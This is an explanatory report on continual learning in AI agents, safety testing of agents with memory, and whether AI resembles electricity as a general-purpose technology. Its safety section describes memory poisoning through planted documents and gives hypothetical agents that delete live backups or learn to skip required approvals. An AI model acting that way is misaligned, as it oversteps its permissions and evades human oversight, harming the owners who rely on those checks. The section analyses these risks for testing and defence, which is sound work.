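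The tests score points on different scales, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared. But results from several tests show that the best performers are not necessarily the best learners. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the final mystery story, although its earlier experience gave it only 2.8 points. Among models starting fresh, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best in the research tasks, but experience did not improve the final quality of their work. Strong models may have less to learn from such tasks. Sonnet 4.6 gained the most on Continual Learning Bench and was also the only model whose final quality in the research tasks clearly improved with experience. This is some evidence that the two tests measure a common ability.

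In the research tasks, the advantage of experience had almost disappeared after 30 minutes, but in the 12-hour experiment, the continuous run stayed ahead to the end. This is probably because the fresh agent had less to recover in the research tasks. It had to rediscover only general lessons from earlier projects, and half an hour was often enough. In the 12-hour experiment, it lost all its work on the current problem every two hours and never had time to catch up.

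Studies of memory systems disagree in a similar way, but both sets of results suggest that some memory is better than none and that a more elaborate system is not reliably better than a simple one. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work and found that every memory setup beat having no memory. However, an added memory system did worse than the memory already built into the harness in 11 of 50 cases. Asawa and colleagues found that some elaborate systems did poorly, but in Continual Learning Bench, ACE lost to a full history, which is itself a form of memory.

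The choice of tasks also affects whether an agent appears to learn. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that many tests put existing tasks in a row with little analysis of what one could teach an agent about the next. They report that such sequences barely distinguish between memory designs, whereas sequences built around shared knowledge do. An agent cannot benefit from experience unrelated to its next task, so a gain of zero may be due to the test. *ContinualSkillBench*, which links 100 tasks in each of five areas, found that working through them in order generally helped, though the size of the benefit varied widely between models and areas.

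None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models of late 2026, and none measured learning over months.

### Safety tests of a system that keeps changing

Developers use safety tests to find out what a system can do and how it behaves. The results describe the system as it was during the test. If an agent keeps learning after release, its abilities and behaviour can change even though its weights stay the same.

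A short test may miss abilities that appear only with time. On *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after 12 hours. For example, testers who stop after two hours, or clear a model's memory after every attempt, may conclude that it cannot break into a well-defended computer network, even if it could with a longer run and notes from earlier attempts.

An agent's behaviour can change as well. Qin and colleagues warn that one wrong assumption or outdated instruction in an agent's workspace could affect many later tasks. For example, an agent might learn on a practice server that deleting old backups quickly frees up space, and then delete backups on a live server. Someone could also plant a misleading document during one task, hoping that the agent will save its contents and act on them later. A safety test that starts with an empty memory would detect neither problem.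 Qin and colleagues did not test deliberate manipulation, so its success rate with these agents is unknown. However, the poker results show that a model's own notes can greatly change its performance.

Testers could measure gain in safety by running the same scenarios on a fresh agent and on one with months of accumulated memory. If the fresh agent refused 98 of 100 harmful requests and the experienced one refused 91, the memory would have made the agent less safe, lowering its refusal rate by 7 percentage points. Memory could also make an agent safer, since agents can learn to be more careful after a mistake.

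A company with millions of users couldn't practically test every agent, because each would have a different memory. It could test a sample at regular intervals and after any major change to how the memory works. It could also have the agent record where each lesson came from and when it applies, as Qin and colleagues suggest, which would make a bad lesson easier to trace and remove.

A true lesson can still lead to bad behaviour, so checking that lessons are true would not be enough. An agent that skips a required approval may correctly learn that this saves time, and the more reliably it learns from results, the more often it will skip approvals. A person can delete that lesson from saved notes. If it is in the weights, the company can go back to an earlier version, but it would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

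## How learning AI differs from electricity as a general-purpose technology

When an AI agent saves a lesson, good or bad, its owner can copy that lesson to other agents. An electric motor stores no lessons to copy, which is the main reason to think AI may be a different kind of general-purpose technology from electricity. Electricity is still the usual comparison because economists know in some detail how it spread and why its benefits took so long to arrive.

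### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in 1995. They defined it as one that spreads to most parts of the economy, keeps getting better, and makes its users' own inventing more productive. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) quotes their example of the third feature, in which electric motors cut the cost of energy and also let factory owners design more efficient factories.

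Electricity has all three marks of a general-purpose technology, though it took decades to spread. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in US factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Farms were much slower, and only about 10% had electricity by 1930. Motors improved quickly. Before 1885 they usually had less than one horsepower, but within about a decade textile mills were using motors of several hundred horsepower. Later inventions that depend on electricity include arc furnaces for recycling scrap steel and the process for making computer chips.

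Economists have applied the term "general-purpose technology" generously. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of 16, from the domestication of plants to the internet. David and Wright worry that history "may not have been long enough" for so many separate revolutions, and suggest treating some as branches of others. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore little guide to how large its effects will be or how soon they will come.

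### Why factories had to change first

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If one broke, a whole room could stop. Devine describes three ways in which factories then used electric motors:

1. Electric line shaft drive, from about 1883. The owner replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
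2. Group drive, from the early 1890s. Several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so the owner could switch off a group that was not in use.
3. Unit drive, which a few manufacturers adopted before 1900 and many more in the 1920s. Each machine had its own motor, so the owner could arrange machines in the order of the work. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could have cranes, lighter roofs and a single storey.

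Replacing the steam engine did little by itself to lower costs, because energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%. If energy made up 2% of a product's cost, saving a quarter of that energy lowered the product's cost by 0.5%.

Reorganising the work brought much larger gains. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. At 25% more output, each item takes a fifth less labour. These figures may overstate the typical gain, because they came from manufacturers who were pleased enough with electricity to describe it at engineers' meetings.

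The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes its main reason, "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Owners had little reason to pull down steam-powered factories that still worked. Working out the details of the new designs for many industries and places also required "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers". David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, as large regional power companies took over from small generators.

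Productivity in US manufacturing then rose sharply. Output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The improvement reached 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Expensive labour was probably another common cause, alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labour and electric power together pushed employers to reorganise. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites studies that attribute between a quarter and half of manufacturing's productivity growth in that decade to electrification.

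Damron also provides rarer evidence from individual factories, using North Carolina's yearly reports on manufacturers to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity compared with those that did not, and their extra machinery and energy explained relatively little of the rise in output per worker. They also did not start running night shifts or making better products, so reorganised work is a plausible explanation for the rest of the rise.

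In the same records, factories with water power were less likely to switch to electricity than those with steam, probably because they had already invested heavily in water power. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made factories more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. So even an owner who knew how to use electricity might have lacked the money or a nearby supply.

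In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that US productivity growth slowed at the start of both the electrical era and the computer era, which they date from 1894 and 1971. A slow start is therefore compatible with large benefits later, but it is weak evidence for them, because a technology that will never produce large benefits also shows none in its first years.

### Two meanings of "general"

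The word "general" means different things in "general-purpose technology" and "artificial general intelligence". *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a 2026 essay, points out that economists judge a technology by how widely people apply it, whereas AI researchers ask what the machine itself can do. Electricity has an enormous range of uses but cannot solve problems. An electric motor can turn a loom or a printing press, but a person has to design those machines.

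In AI, too, how widely a system is used can differ from how many jobs it can do. Spelling checkers are in almost every office but do one small job, while a laboratory's unreleased model may be able to do thousands of jobs and have only a few hundred users.

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The essay argues that this is the economists' meaning of "general-purpose", but a model that nobody used could still meet the definition. It seems closer to a weaker version of the AI researchers' meaning, one that leaves out the comparison to humans.

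A model that can do many kinds of task is more likely to be widely used, because a firm can try it on contracts, customer letters and accounts. Whether the firm keeps using it depends on other factors such as cost, reliability and the law.

### Who learns from experience

The case that AI differs from electricity has four steps:

1. Electricity improved with experience, but people did the learning. A motor that had driven looms for ten years was no better at driving them. Engineers noticed what worked, described it at meetings and used it in their next design. Henry Ford openly promoted the details of his company's production methods, which helped them spread in the 1920s.
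2. An AI system can do some of this learning itself, by saving notes on one task and using them on the next.
3. It can adapt to a new use with less redesign. Unit drive often required a new building, while an AI assistant may need only instructions and access to some files.
4. Every copy of the system can receive what one copy has learned. Training an experienced engineer takes years, but copying a file takes seconds.

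The second step is partly true. Agents improve with experience, but the best system in Asawa and colleagues' tests closed only about a quarter of the gap between its starting score and the maximum.

The third step is weaker than it looks. Factories that attached an electric motor to their old shafts also needed very little redesign, and they gained little. An office can make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a bank takes 12 days to decide on a loan because the application waits four days in each of three departments' queues. If an AI assistant cuts the time each department spends writing its report from two hours to ten minutes, the applicant will still wait about 12 days. To shorten the wait, the bank would have to change who decides what, and in which order.

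Offices may be harder to redesign than factories. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, warns that a firm's data and procedures do not wear out as buildings do. A factory owner eventually had to replace an old mill and could then build a better one, but nothing similar forces a bank to replace a bad approval process.

The fourth step has a precedent in ordinary software. When a programmer fixes a bug, an update can carry the fix to millions of computers. Email providers have long used spam reports from some users to block spam for others. A system would be new if it worked out lessons for itself across many kinds of work, without anyone having to decide in advance what it should learn.

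### One lesson at a thousand sites

AI agents could save time by sharing what they learn. Suppose a company runs one AI agent at each of 1,000 sites, and each agent needs ten hours to learn how to deal with a common fault in a supplier's invoices. The agents would spend 10,000 hours in total if they all learned separately, but only ten if one learned and the others received the lesson without extra work.

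Some sites will have different invoices, so the lesson will not work there. Others may handle confidential records, and their owners may refuse to join any shared memory. The rest should check the lesson before relying on it. The total might be as follows, using invented but reasonable figures.

| Sites | Hours at each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 that learns the lesson | 10 | 10 |
| 200 with different invoices, which learn their own | 10 | 2,000 |
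| 99 that do not share lessons, for privacy reasons | 10 | 990 |
| 700 that check the lesson and use it | 1 | 700 |
| All 1,000 | | 3,700 |

Sharing the lesson still saves 6,300 hours, or 63%. Nearly all the remaining hours go to checking and to the sites that cannot use the lesson, so making the first agent learn faster would save little time.

The time saved also depends on the lesson being right. If a mistake gets past the check at all 700 sites and takes more than nine hours to fix at each, sharing the lesson will have wasted more time than it saved. Agents that learn separately also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same one on the same day. With hundreds of separate attempts, one agent may also find a better method than the first agent's.

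A fair comparison must also allow for people sharing what they learn. Engineers in 1901 could read about one another's factories. If people at each of those 700 sites needed three hours to read and apply a colleague's well-written report, the total would be 5,100 hours. Copying the lesson between AI agents would take 1,400 fewer hours. Neither a report nor a saved note helps much if the lesson is hard to put into words.

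### Where the lessons go at present

Most released models have fixed weights, so a lesson from one customer's work can improve the model everyone else uses only if the developer obtains the data with permission, chooses what is worth learning, and trains, tests and releases a new version. People at the company make most of these decisions, much as engineers at a motor manufacturer decided which complaints to act on. The big difference is that a model's users can often switch to the new version the same day, whereas a factory had to buy the improved motor.

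Developers can collect lessons deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next training run. This could teach a model many kinds of work, but it is closer to instruction than to a system learning from its own experience.

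A company whose AI agents share one set of saved notes could give all of them a new lesson within minutes, without involving the developer. But the lesson would usually stay inside that company, and rival companies have good reasons not to exchange theirs. Most AI products of late 2026 therefore do not learn from all their users at once, though nothing in principle prevents it. Researchers disagree about whether this would require weights that change after release.

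### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think electricity is a good comparison for AI. Their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls even electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

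Much of their argument, as Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises it, is that new methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications move at different speeds. Adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, and many systems in use still depend on statistical tools that are decades old. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan gives language models as an example of a new method and an AI code editor as an example of an application, and warns of a "big gap between models and products".

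A better AI model speeds up few of the steps needed before a hospital can depend on it. A model may read scans better than most doctors on a test, but someone still has to connect it to the records system, try it on local patients, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and persuade an insurer to accept that decision.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel finds the same pattern among ordinary users, describing them as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

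Critics reply that the comparison assumes AI will stay a tool. According to theahura, the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it can do everything people can. If it can, theahura argues, it follows almost by definition that no jobs will remain. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people might still have work if computing power were scarce and better used elsewhere, or if customers preferred to deal with a person. The argument is also about the eventual outcome, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is largely about how long it will take to get there.

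David explains that factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because they had to wait for enough people who understood the new designs. Electricity could not train those people or do their work, but a sufficiently capable AI system could provide much of the expertise needed to put AI to use. It might study a bank's loan process, propose a new one, write the software and explain it to the staff. If so, one of the main causes of delay would shrink as AI improved.

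Other causes of slow adoption would remain. The North Carolina factories were also short of money and power lines, and AI needs data centres, electricity and chips. Being easy to copy also does not guarantee that information technology spreads faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that Americans adopted electricity faster than computers, and more evenly across industries, even though computer prices fell much more quickly.

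The two sides also disagree about who decides how AI is developed and used. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". Today's evidence mostly supports their view, since people still choose what to train, release and buy. That could change if companies let AI systems make more of those decisions.

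Rising test scores do not settle the dispute. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, but methods can improve that fast while adoption remains slow. It would be stronger evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology if many firms reorganised their work within a year or two and AI systems did most of the planning.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues, of the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, ask which of three older inventions generative AI most resembles. The light bulb made work safer and easier, but it stopped raising productivity once every workplace had one. The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, led to further inventions, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope made research itself more effective. Economists call such a tool an "invention of a method of invention", and it can raise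 the growth rate for as long as the research continues.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that output per hour would otherwise grow by 1% a year. The light bulb adds 10% to output per hour over the first five years and nothing afterwards. The dynamo also adds 10% in the first five years, then leads to three more inventions that each add 5%, in years 10, 15 and 20. The microscope raises yearly growth from 1% to 1.5%. The table shows how much higher output per hour is than it would have been without each invention.

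| | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Dynamo | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Microscope | 2.5% | 10% | 28% |

The microscope has the smallest effect at first and the largest in the end. The example assumes that faster research keeps producing benefits at the same rate, which may be optimistic if the easiest discoveries come first.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They base this on its spread, the further inventions it has prompted, its continuing improvement, and signs that it helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise. They are more cautious about timing, because firms have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. An earlier version of their paper adds that past growth includes benefits from older computers and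 software that are now fading, so generative AI must make up for their loss before it can raise growth above its recent trend.

Their evidence about productivity comes mainly from single tasks. In studies they cite, call centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers finished tasks almost 56% faster. Yet in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, more than 80% of firms using generative AI had seen no tangible effect on overall earnings. These results are compatible if most firms had sped up some tasks without reorganising around them. The results also come from models much weaker than those of late 2026.

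In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence: A Historical Perspective* (2022), Ben Garfinkel suggests that AI might be one of the few general-purpose technologies, like domesticated crops and the steam engine, that support changes as deep as the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, especially if it eventually replaces most human labour. Most general-purpose technologies changed the economy a good deal, but far less than those revolutions did. Two revolutions are too few to show how likely this is for AI, but they show that a technology can have larger effects than electricity did.

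### What recent productivity figures can show

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). This is strong evidence that AI had not yet caused an economy-wide boom comparable to the manufacturing boom of the 1920s.

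It is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. Suppose workers use AI for a tenth of all working hours and get 14% more done in those hours, as in the call centre study. Output per hour across the economy then rises by 1.4%. Spread over four years, this adds about 0.35 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects productivity. New machinery or the closure of unproductive firms could equally cause a rise of that size.

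Output per hour also differs from the measure David and Wright use, which accounts for capital as well as labour. Output per hour can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. The difference matters because spending on data centres is heavy. Neither measure captures changes in quality well. If a lawyer uses AI to check a contract more thoroughly but charges the same fee, official figures may show no improvement.

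### AI that helps to improve AI

A possible fourth difference is that AI can help develop its successors. Electric motors also helped make electrical equipment, and General Electric's factory in Schenectady, New York, was using 43 of them for this by 1892. But the motors only powered the machines, and people designed the next motor. An AI system can write code for the next model, propose experiments and analyse their results.

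How much this speeds up progress depends on the parts of the work that AI does not speed up. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to writing code and half to waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 62.5% as long, so it is 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because the training runs would still take as long as before.

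Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

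The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

Both statements may be true. If each new model takes twice as much research work as the last, and AI doubles the work the same staff can do, new models will keep arriving at the old pace. AI would then be responsible for much of the progress without making it any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to more recent work, or have been less careful in an interview than the company was in its report. The capability measure is internal, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.
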